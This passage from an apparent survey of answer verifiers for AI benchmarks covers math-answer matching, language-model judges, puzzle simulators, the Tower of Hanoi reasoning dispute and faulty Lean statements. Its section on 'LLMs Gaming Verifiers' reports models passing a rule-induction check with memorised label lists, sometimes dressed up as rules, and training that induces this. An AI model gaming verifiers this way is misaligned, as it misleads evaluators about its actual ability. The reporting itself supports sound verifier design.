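Extraction can damage an answer before normalisation. If the program ends the box at the first closing brace, it cuts `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` down to `\frac{1`. If it takes the last number in the response, it turns 1/2 into 2. Some programs also run extraction on the reference answer, including the mathematics evaluator in the OpenCompass evaluation toolkit. A program that looks only for LaTeX might find nothing in a bare reference such as "1/2", and then no response could match. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* has an option that adds LaTeX markers to both answers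 before parsing. If the reference is missing, it returns an error instead of rejecting the response.

Answers that contain variables need a symbolic test. An algebra program, usually the Python library SymPy, subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. This shows that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equal, although the strings differ. Simplification can take a very long time, so symeval, an open-source answer checker, stops after five seconds by default. A correct but complicated answer can therefore be marked wrong.

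Two answers can also be equal without both being right. The symeval documentation shows it accepting 2/4 for 1/2, which is sensible unless the task was to reduce 2/4 to lowest terms. In a task family on simplifying expressions, a model could copy the expression from the prompt into the answer box and pass the symbolic test every time. The verifier for such a family must check the answer's form as well as its value.

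Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, combines all four steps, and many benchmarks and training programs use it. It has one setting for finding answers in LaTeX and another for plain expressions such as "1/2". Hugging Face adopted it for its public leaderboard of open models after complaints about the previous scoring. In 2024, for example, SandInTheDunes passed on a report that the leaderboard had counted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's correct mathematics answers as invalid (*Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, the new verifier reshuffled the ranking and raised many models' scores substantially.

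### An audit with rewritten answers

Testing a verifier normally requires someone to decide which answers are correct. In the September 2026 audit *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin avoided this by rewriting reference answers, which were already known to be right, and using the verifier to compare each rewrite with the original. Some rewrites keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop after `\frac{1}{2}`, and if the verifier rejects one of these, that is a false rejection. Other rewrites change the meaning, for instance by adding 1 to a number, and accepting one of those is a false acceptance.

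Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,990 from mathematics datasets and 2,000 synthetic, and ran the results through four verifier configurations. This produced 307,420 verdicts. Two configurations are Math-Verify with different settings. The third is a program from the DeepSeek-Math project that tidies both strings and compares them. The fourth is a cascade that tries a string comparison, then a numerical one, then a symbolic one.

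| Verifier | Correct rewrites tested | Accepted | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% |

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the verifier returns any verdict, rather than crashing or timing out. The cascade accepted every correct rewrite it judged, so it missed correct rewrites only when it failed to parse them. It returned no verdict on any of the unreduced fractions or sets. Reporting coverage separately matters because a verifier that always crashes will appear to reject every wrong answer correctly if the software records crashes as rejections.

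The simple string comparison ranks first partly because of how Xin scored the test. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle, so the number of tests varies, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The string comparison was exempt from 2,696 rewrites involving sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. If exempt rewrites counted, its acceptance rate would be about 87%, the same as the cascade's, and the plain-expression setting's would fall to about 42%. The exemptions are a fair way to look for bugs, but the results on all 31,266 rewrites are more useful for choosing a verifier.

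The synthetic answers also affect the ranking. Xin added them because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in the datasets. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade narrowly overtakes the string comparison.

On the full set of 31,266 rewrites, the two Math-Verify settings disagreed 49.9% of the time. Some disagreement was inevitable, because more than a quarter of these rewrites were of kinds that the plain-expression setting does not claim to handle. The disagreement is still large for two settings of one library, and if a paper says only that it "used Math-Verify", readers cannot tell which verdicts it would have produced. The version matters too. *HuggingFace library for verifying mathematical answers* (Kydlíček, 2025) lists 17 releases between January 2025 and January 2026, four of them on the same day. Xin also had to pin the version of the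 parser that Math-Verify depends on, because the parser's behaviour differs between versions.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of false rejections in the LaTeX setting and 74.1% in the plain-expression setting. Both settings accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it when a full stop or line break followed. Hugging Face had earlier estimated that a standard evaluation program accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to LaTeX parsing. Xin argues that the problem is instead careless string cleanup, which is much easier to fix.

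The 93% partly reflects the choice of tests, because half of the rewrites changed only whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX setting rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, so sets were about as likely to fail but much rarer in the test. Xin's argument still largely holds, because the same setting accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions and almost all the rewritten square roots, which require more mathematics than ignoring a full stop.

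The audit did not measure the effect on any model's benchmark score. Models do not produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, so the effect would vary between models. For example, a verifier that rejects full stops could cause a model that always ends its answer with one to lose nearly all of its score, while leaving the score of a model that never does so unchanged. The acceptance rates therefore cannot be used to correct published scores.

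### How much error to allow in a number

Models round their answers, and computers store most decimals inexactly, so numerical tests usually allow a small difference. With a relative tolerance t, the verifier accepts an answer a for a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ t × |r|

The cascade in Xin's audit uses t = 0.0001. For a reference of 100, the largest difference it allows is 0.01, so it rejects 101. For a reference of 10,000, the limit is 1, so it accepts 10,001. For a reference of 1,000,000, the limit is 100.

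Xin tested this with 1,287 whole-number answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected every wrong answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false-acceptance rate was 16.0%, but this depends mainly on the share of large numbers in the test. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

This fault is easy to introduce when a benchmark generates new cases from old ones, because the numbers often get bigger. In Cheng and colleagues' triangle example, the source problem's answer is 468 and the variant's is 11,748. Under the cascade's tolerance, 469 would fail on the original, but 11,749 would pass on the variant. This looser check would make the variant slightly easier to get right, even if its geometry were no easier.

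A stricter tolerance accepts fewer wrong answers but can reject correct answers that have been rounded. The checker in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* uses a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, so under that rule alone an off-by-one answer would pass only if the reference were at least a billion. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of correct answers that verifiers reject, includes 85.71 as a correct answer for 600/7. The exact value is 85.714…, so the relative difference is about 0.00005, which is within the cascade's tolerance but exceeds one part in a billion.

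No single tolerance works for both 85.71 and 10,001. It is better to require exact equality for whole numbers and fractions, and to allow rounding only for questions that require a decimal answer. The prompt can then specify the number of decimal places. This is simpler for a generated benchmark than for questions collected from the web, because whoever writes the generator knows its answer type and can store the appropriate rule with each case.

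### Correct responses that rules reject

Researchers have also measured false rejections on answers written by models. Xu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems, four times. They kept the 226,000 responses whose boxed answer had been marked wrong by Prime Verifier, a rule-based program often used in training. Two language models checked these against the reference answers and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The team reviewed 200 of those by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

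The figure of more than 38% is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of responses. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so Prime Verifier wrongly rejected roughly 9% of them. That is still enough to change a ranking if some models write their answers in awkward forms more often than others.

Words were the most common cause of mismatches between equivalent answers, as when the reference answer was "16,3,1,1" and the model wrote "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as k < −5 instead of the interval (−∞, −5). A few of the examples are debatable. For instance, Xu and colleagues treat 1.3% as equivalent to 1.27%, but many teachers would not.

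Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared three rule-based verifiers on responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o decided which responses were correct, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The team also tested the verifiers on WebInstruct-Verified, a collection of questions from physics, finance and other subjects. The percentages of correct responses that each verifier accepted, all written by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, were:

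| Verifier | Average of four mathematics datasets | Lowest of the four | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL, mainly string matching | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 93% | 88% | 47% |

VERL's string matching missed 14% of correct answers, which is the paper's headline figure for rules. The two programs that can interpret LaTeX missed about half as many. For all three programs, at least 98% of the responses they accepted were correct. They were much less reliable outside mathematics, where answers more often contain units and phrases.

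Acceptance was lower for the two strongest models than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to compare. One such answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference was the equivalent binomial coefficient C(n, 4). If they are right, rule-based verifiers tend to understate the best models' lead, and will do so more as benchmarks move to harder problems with more complicated answers.

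A third study, *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports a far lower acceptance rate. It used 50,000 answers that the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a small language model that the team had trained as a verifier accepted 78.7%. For example, the rules rejected "4.9 N·m" for a reference of "4.9 J", which is the same amount of work in different units, and the trained model accepted it.

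This comparison favours the trained model, because the test measured agreement with Gemini and the model was trained on Gemini's judgments. The sample also contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the test did not measure false acceptances. The result is good evidence that Math-Verify is a poor choice for questions from many subjects, but it only weakly supports the claim that the trained model is a good verifier.

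### Language models as verifiers

A language model can serve as the verifier if its prompt contains the reference answer, the answer to be checked and an instruction to classify them as matching or not. Most set-ups also include the question, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on it. For example, π/4 and 45° are equivalent if the question asks for an angle. The verifier may output its verdict immediately or after some reasoning. It can recognize equivalences that would each need a separate rule in a rule-based verifier, such as a chemical name and its formula, or the letter of a multiple-choice option and its text.

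Two unrelated benchmarks, both named VerifyBench, test how well this works. The first, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, contains 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled every response. The percentages of correct verdicts by type of answer were:

| Verifier | Numbers | Expressions | Multiple choice | Text | Average |
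|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 83.6% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 8.6% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8% | 63.6% | 56.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 90.2% | 96.8% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 92.6% | 95.8% |

Math-Verify beats the small Llama model on numbers and expressions, the types of answer it was written for. Its scores on multiple choice and text are suspiciously low. Half the responses are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. Excessive strictness therefore cannot explain a score of 8.6%. Yan and colleagues may have counted a failure to parse as an incorrect verdict even when the response was wrong. If so, the score mostly measures how many responses Math-Verify can parse, and the gap between rules and language models would be smaller if parsing failures were treated as rejections.

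The generator's stored answer is valuable even when a language model makes the comparison. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer from the prompt, Qwen3-32B's accuracy in judging answers fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, because the model then had to solve the problem itself.

Language models reject some correct answers. They often fail to recognize a correct list whose values are in a different order, or an unsimplified expression that equals the reference. Their more worrying error is accepting incorrect answers. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two, and human annotators found that 709 of the responses were wrong. The team takes this as a sign that larger models tend to accept incorrect answers. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on this set at 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% that a verifier would get by rejecting everything.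 The low scores do not describe ordinary use, because the set was deliberately built from disputes, but they suggest that asking another model is a poor way to settle a disputed verdict.

The second benchmark is by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, and has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Its responses all come from one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and average more than 4,500 tokens. Li, Li and colleagues compared general-purpose language models with xVerify, a family of models trained specifically to check answers. Given the full response and allowed only a short reply, two of the verifiers performed as follows:

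| Verifier | Correct verdicts | Correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C | 91.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% | 93.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, rejected fewer correct responses than xVerify but made more mistakes overall. According to the paper, 45% of the responses were correct, so the table implies that Qwen2.5-7B accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones and xVerify about 4%. xVerify rejected the largest share of correct responses in mathematics, where it accepted only 54% of them, while Qwen accepted 92%. On these figures, neither would be a safe choice for a mathematics benchmark, whatever its overall accuracy.

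However, a general-purpose model can match a trained one when it has enough tokens to reason. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B gave 91.1% correct verdicts and accepted 93.7% of the correct responses, at least as good as xVerify on both measures. With a limit of eight tokens, it produced no valid verdicts. A language model's coverage therefore depends on its token limit, just as a symbolic checker's depends on its time limit.

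Li, Li and colleagues also varied the verifier's input. Giving it the full response avoided a separate extraction step and raised xVerify-9B-C's accuracy from 89.1% to 91.0%. But a long response may mention the right value before ending with a wrong one. The human annotators marked such responses wrong, and a verifier that reads the whole text has to do the same. For a benchmark whose prompt already requires a boxed answer, sending only the question and the extracted answer takes less compute and leaves less text that could mislead the verifier.

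Language models used as verifiers are also susceptible to empty or meaningless responses, which they sometimes accept as correct, as Huang and colleagues found.

### Consulting a model only after a rejection

Rules seldom accept wrong answers, and language models recognize correct answers in more forms, so several teams combine them. A hybrid verifier applies the rules first, then uses a language model to recheck only the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for this purpose, teaching it to recognize Prime Verifier's false rejections. Because TinyV checks only rejected answers and replies with a single word, it added about 6% overhead to a training run.

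Huang and colleagues measured what this arrangement gains on the four mathematics datasets. The language model here is the verifier from General-Reasoner, and the figures are averages over the datasets:

| Verifier | Correct responses accepted | Accepted responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 92.9% | 99.5% |
| Language model alone | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Math-Verify, then the language model | 98.8% | 99.1% |

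The hybrid accepted more correct responses than either part alone, and few additional wrong ones. The rules helped a weaker model even more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B alone accepted only 76% of correct responses, because its reasoning sometimes led to the wrong verdict on simple matches. Running Math-Verify first raised this to 96%.

A language model that rechecks only the answers the rules reject reduces false rejections, but it cannot correct the rules' false acceptances and may add its own. The cascade's 10,001 would still pass, because the language model would never receive it. The hybrid also does not help if both parts depend on the same faulty extraction. TinyV uses Prime Verifier's extracted answer, so it still misses a correct answer outside the box.

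The size of the risk depends on how many wrong answers the language model has to check. Suppose the rules reject 7% of correct answers and all wrong ones, and the language model then rescues 80% of the rejected correct answers and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. For two models that each answer 1,000 cases, the expected results are:

| Model being tested | Truly correct | Accepted by rules | Accepted by hybrid |
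|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 744 | about 793 |
| Weak | 100 | 93 | about 117 |

The hybrid corrects most of the error in the strong model's score. For the weak model, it replaces a small underestimate with a larger overestimate, because it accepts 18 of the 900 wrong answers and recovers only about 6 correct ones. Very hard cases produce the same imbalance for every model. An evaluator can limit the overestimate by reviewing a sample of the rejections that the language model overturned, which takes much less work than reviewing all the responses.

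A hybrid also makes rescoring less exact. The rules give the same verdicts when rerun with the same version and settings, but the language model's verdicts can vary between runs. Saving each verdict and whether the rules or the language model produced it preserves the original score and shows how much of it depends on the language model. For a task family with whole-number answers in a fixed format, exact comparison should reject so few correct answers that a second check by a language model is unnecessary.

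## Checking a proposed solution against the rules

For puzzles with many solutions, the verifier checks the model's proposal against the rules instead of a reference answer.

### An expression in Game24

Apart from trivial rewritings, the only way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 is `8 / (3 - 8/3)`. A Game24 verifier can check this solution in three steps.

It first parses the text into a tree of operations, without executing anything the model wrote.

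Next, the verifier collects the numbers in the tree and compares them with the numbers in the case, counting repeats. The expression contains 8, 3, 8 and 3, which matches the case. A verifier that ignored repeats would also accept `3 * 8`, which equals 24 but uses only two of the four numbers.

Finally, it calculates the value. Computers normally store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. In Python, exact and floating-point arithmetic give different results:

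| Step | Exact fractions | Floating-point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 3 | 8/3 | 2.6666666666666665 |
| 3 − 8/3 | 1/3 | 0.3333333333333335 |
| 8 / (3 − 8/3) | 24 | 23.99999999999999 |

A verifier that tests whether the floating-point result equals 24 therefore rejects the only solution. Python's `Fraction` type avoids this by storing the numerator and denominator as whole numbers. A small tolerance would also work for four numbers up to 100, because the denominator of the result cannot exceed 100³ and a wrong value therefore differs from a whole-number target by at least one millionth. The bug is easy to overlook in testing because some fractional cases pass, such as `77 / (65 - 43) * 8`, which has an intermediate value of 3.5 that floating-point can represent exactly.

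An answer that divides by zero, such as `8 / (3 - 3)`, has no value, so the verifier should mark it wrong instead of crashing.

### A sequence of moves

For a puzzle solved in moves, the verifier is a simulator. It keeps track of the current position and plays the model's moves one at a time. Srivastava and colleagues give pseudocode for BeyondBench's Tower of Hanoi verifier, in which all the disks start on peg A and must end on peg C. For every move, it checks that the named disk is on top of its peg and that the destination is empty or has a larger disk on top. With two disks, where disk 1 is the smaller, a correct solution goes as follows:

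| Move | Why it is legal | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| Disk 1 from A to B | disk 1 is on top, B is empty | 2 | 1 | empty |
| Disk 2 from A to C | disk 2 is on top, C is empty | empty | 1 | 2 |
| Disk 1 from B to C | disk 1 is smaller than disk 2 | empty | empty | 2, 1 |

The verifier stops at the first illegal move and returns "invalid". If every move is legal but the disks are not all on peg C at the end, it returns "incomplete". Otherwise, it counts the moves and returns "suboptimal" if the number is not 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose the model first moves disk 1 to C, then to B, and continues as in the table. It solves the puzzle legally in four moves, but the verifier rejects the solution as suboptimal because the minimum is three.

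Rejecting a valid solution for being too long is correct if the prompt asks for the fewest moves, but it is a false rejection if the prompt only asks the model to move the tower. Tower of Hanoi has unlimited solutions but only one shortest solution, so a verifier that requires the shortest could just as well compare the response with a stored list of moves. The requirement also changes what the benchmark measures, because a model that makes a wrong move and recovers gets no more credit than one that breaks the rules. Since the verifier already distinguishes longer valid solutions from rule violations, a benchmark could report the share of valid solutions and the share of shortest ones separately.

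The required count of 2ⁿ − 1 moves also assumes that every disk starts on peg A. BeyondBench's pseudocode does start them there, but its main text mentions random starting positions. From most other positions, the shortest solution takes fewer moves, so this verifier would reject it.

A verifier can check that a solution is valid using only the rules, but it must know the optimum to check that the solution is the best. BeyondBench's N-Queens verifier compares each pair of queens and accepts any placement without a conflict, which takes only 2,016 comparisons on a 64 × 64 board. The graph-colouring verifier also checks whether the model used as few colours as possible. For planar graphs, the pseudocode takes the minimum from Brooks' theorem, which gives only an upper bound, and for dense random graphs it uses an estimate. The verifier accepts colourings that use more colours than necessary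 if this figure is too high, and rejects optimal ones if it is too low. The verifier also treats the highest colour number as the number of colours used, so a colouring with colours 1, 2 and 5 counts as having five.

Other researchers use different rules for the same puzzle. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts Tower of Hanoi solutions of any length but counts putting a disk back on the peg it came from as an error. Tower of Hanoi scores are comparable only if their verifiers enforce the same rules.

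### Full marks or partial credit

Most simulators give a point only if the whole sequence is correct. As in the example of reading a matrix in spiral order, small independent errors add up, and a model with accuracy p per move completes L moves with probability pᴸ. When p is 99.9%, the results are:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a full solution | Average share of moves before the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
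| 8 | 255 | 77% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 63% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 24% |

Each extra disk more than doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles, giving credit only for fully valid solutions. They hypothesize that the scores of a model that reasons algorithmically should decline gradually as puzzles grow, while an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But their formula for Tower of Hanoi, pᴸ, also predicts an abrupt collapse for a model that follows the right algorithm and makes occasional mistakes, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from the shape of the curve.

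Partial credit makes the decline more gradual, as the last column shows, but it can reward a model that moves the smallest disk back and forth, making only legal moves and never solving the puzzle. Scoring the distance between the final position and the goal would avoid this, though it would give a model credit for stopping halfway. The full solution is the natural main score for a puzzle. Recording the position of the first illegal move is also useful because it shows how a response failed.

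### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that set off a long argument about what puzzle scores mean. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could vary:

| Puzzle | Goal | Main rules | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks to the third peg | move only top disks, never onto a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
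| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one gap | go forward only, by sliding one cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | take n actors and their n agents across a river | respect the boat's capacity, and never leave an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | rearrange n blocks into a given stack | move only top blocks | grows roughly in proportion to n |

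The models could not use tools and had to list every move in a response of up to 64,000 tokens. A program extracted the list, and a simulator played the moves and recorded the first illegal one. The simulators accepted valid solutions of any length. The team collected 25 responses from each model at each problem size and kept only those in the requested format. This prevents badly formatted answers from counting as reasoning failures, but it can mean that a score is based on fewer responses.

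The reasoning models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Their accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks on Tower of Hanoi, and they mostly failed River Crossing with three or more pairs. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model also began to write less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

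### Impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Claude Opus, pointed out that some of Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing cases had no solution because they used a three-person boat with six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states that a boat for k people can get any number of pairs across if k is at least 4, and otherwise at most 2k − 1 pairs, which is five for a three-person boat.

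A simulator cannot reveal this mistake because it correctly rejects every sequence of moves. The zeros for six or more pairs therefore don't measure the models' ability. Lawsen also claims that models received zeros for correctly recognizing that the puzzle was impossible, but cites no example.

Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version. The failures at three pairs remain, because three pairs can cross in a boat for two. But those failures may have been particular to the models in the study. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable cases, ten times each, and it had little trouble with boats for two or four people.

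Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This case is easier than it looks because nobody ever has to leave their partner. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this takes everyone across in 197 trips. Four or five pairs with a boat for three require more careful planning, and Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often on those puzzles. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and success with 100 pairs does not show that the model can plan well.

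### Long answers

Lawsen's other main objection is that the models reached their token limit, or expected to. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit of 64,000, but one for 13 disks takes about 82,000. The objection is correct for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed all those with more than 12 disks.

The token limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models repeat the whole list at every step, which would have put the limit at around seven disks. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that the models choose to stop early. As evidence, Lawsen quotes a response from someone else's replication in which a model stopped to avoid making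 its answer too long.

The simulator's records show that stopping early doesn't explain all the failures, though it may explain some. A model that only stops early leaves an incomplete list of legal moves, but Shojaee and colleagues report that the models typically made an illegal move around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks, and within about the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

A constant rate of small errors accumulating over a long answer does not explain the results well. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and a model would complete the 31 moves for five disks only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, so its errors must have become more frequent in larger puzzles. It also sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

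Shojaee and colleagues tested this differently, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk cases and collapsed at nine. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but it does not rule out accumulating errors, because a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most probable token.

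### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves. They answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and admits that the test was small. The result is plausible because the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that the models worked the solution out.

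The program and the list of moves test different things. A model can know the procedure and still lose track of the disks while carrying it out. Apple's own results support this, since the models failed at about the same number of disks even when Shojaee and colleagues put the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt.

Shojaee and colleagues report the same result for Checker Jumping and conclude that the models struggle to execute given steps. That conclusion is less secure because the algorithm they supplied is a search. It tries possible moves and backtracks when one fails, so a model following it still has to explore many dead ends.

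Lawsen objects that the Blocks World prompt does not match the verifier. The prompt quoted in the comment calls for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepts any valid sequence. Finding a valid sequence is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on all large cases. A model that followed the prompt would therefore have attempted a much harder task than the verifier checked. The prompt in Apple's revised version requires only a sequence of moves, so the objection does not apply there.

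### Smaller steps and later models

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt puzzles with three to ten disks a few moves at a time, which should help if long answers are the main problem. They asked for a fixed number of moves, gave the model the resulting position, and asked for the next batch. Success still fell sharply from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns instead, the copies began to struggle at four. They made few illegal moves but often went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

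In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move only one disk with each tool call, while software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they also fell into loops. The token limit did not cut off any response in the one-pass runs. The study has only single runs, so the exact disk counts at which the models failed are unreliable, but both replications suggest that failure at around eight disks was not just an effect of answer length.

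Showing the model the current position after every move also changes the task. A model can write out a complete solution by following a familiar pattern, but when it makes one move at a time, it has to choose well from any position it reaches, including unusual ones caused by its own detours. The poorer results may reflect this added difficulty.

Despite the objections, these experiments show that several models from 2025 could not reliably carry out a Tower of Hanoi procedure for a few hundred moves in text, even with enough tokens and a description of the algorithm. The experiments do not establish Apple's broader conclusion about the limits of reasoning models.

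Utsho and colleagues found a similar pattern in some later models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a size that varied by puzzle. Those models also date from 2025, so the results do not show how large a puzzle the best current models can solve. The size at which models fail is more useful for comparing them than the fact that they fail.

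### Rules that test a substitute

A rule checker can also be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi observe that rules for matching answers err mostly by rejecting correct responses, while rules that test a substitute for the intended property tend to accept wrong ones.

For example, each task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a suitable rule is that trains with a red car go east. The same rule can be written in many ways, so a common way to verify it is to apply it to the trains and check whether it gives the right labels.

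Some models passed this check without finding a rule. They listed the label of each train, such as "train0 goes east" and "train1 goes west". The list is correct for every train in the task, but it contains no reason why the trains go in different directions and can't be used to classify a new train.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and apply the model's original answer again. A rule about red cars still works, while a list that mentions train0 fails because no train has that name any more. The effect on the 250 hardest tasks was large:

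| Model | Passes after renaming | Passes only with the original names | Score without the renaming test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 task | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 tasks | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 tasks | 77% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 tasks | 7% |

The smallest GPT-5 model ranks last of the four with the renaming test, but it would rank first with the weaker verifier. Only some models exploit the gap in the weaker verifier, so false acceptances of this kind raise some scores more than others.

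Some answers put the list inside a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1, or car1_1" and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to conceal what they were doing. A simpler possibility is that the models wrote the list as a rule because the task asked for one.

They attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, and a training experiment supports this. They trained two copies of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for about 500 steps, rewarding one for correct labels and the other for answers that also survived renaming. In the first copy, the two measures began to diverge around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the second, the gap stayed near zero. But such training does not always produce the behaviour. Two released Olmo-3 models trained this way never listed labels in the evaluation,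 and neither did GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could still pass by describing each eastbound train by its particular combination of colours and lengths. Testing the answer on newly generated trains would catch this too, but it could reject a reasonable rule that fits all the given examples if that rule differs from the generator's hidden rule.

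### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proofs have the strictest rule checkers. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel tests every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, but the statement may not express the problem its author had in mind.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five Lean benchmarks, in 13 versions, for such errors. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof of a defect. Both totals can count the same problem more than once, because several versions share problems and one problem can trigger multiple warnings. Half of the 398 come from one benchmark that introduced unproved statements as axioms, which a model could cite instead of proving anything.

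Some defects in formal statements come from Lean's conventions. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "if x − y = 0, then x = y" is true in ordinary arithmetic but false for these numbers, because x = 2 and y = 3 satisfy the condition without being equal. A model's failure to prove this statement is therefore not a mistake.

Other defects make a problem trivial. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, concerned the smallest period N of a sequence. The formal version assumed that no number below N was a period, but its definition counted 0 as a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could prove the statement in a few words without any combinatorics.

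Judging whether a formal statement is faulty can be hard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a textbook exercise about linear maps whose formal version omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional. They call the condition essential, but the formal statement is true without it, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions.

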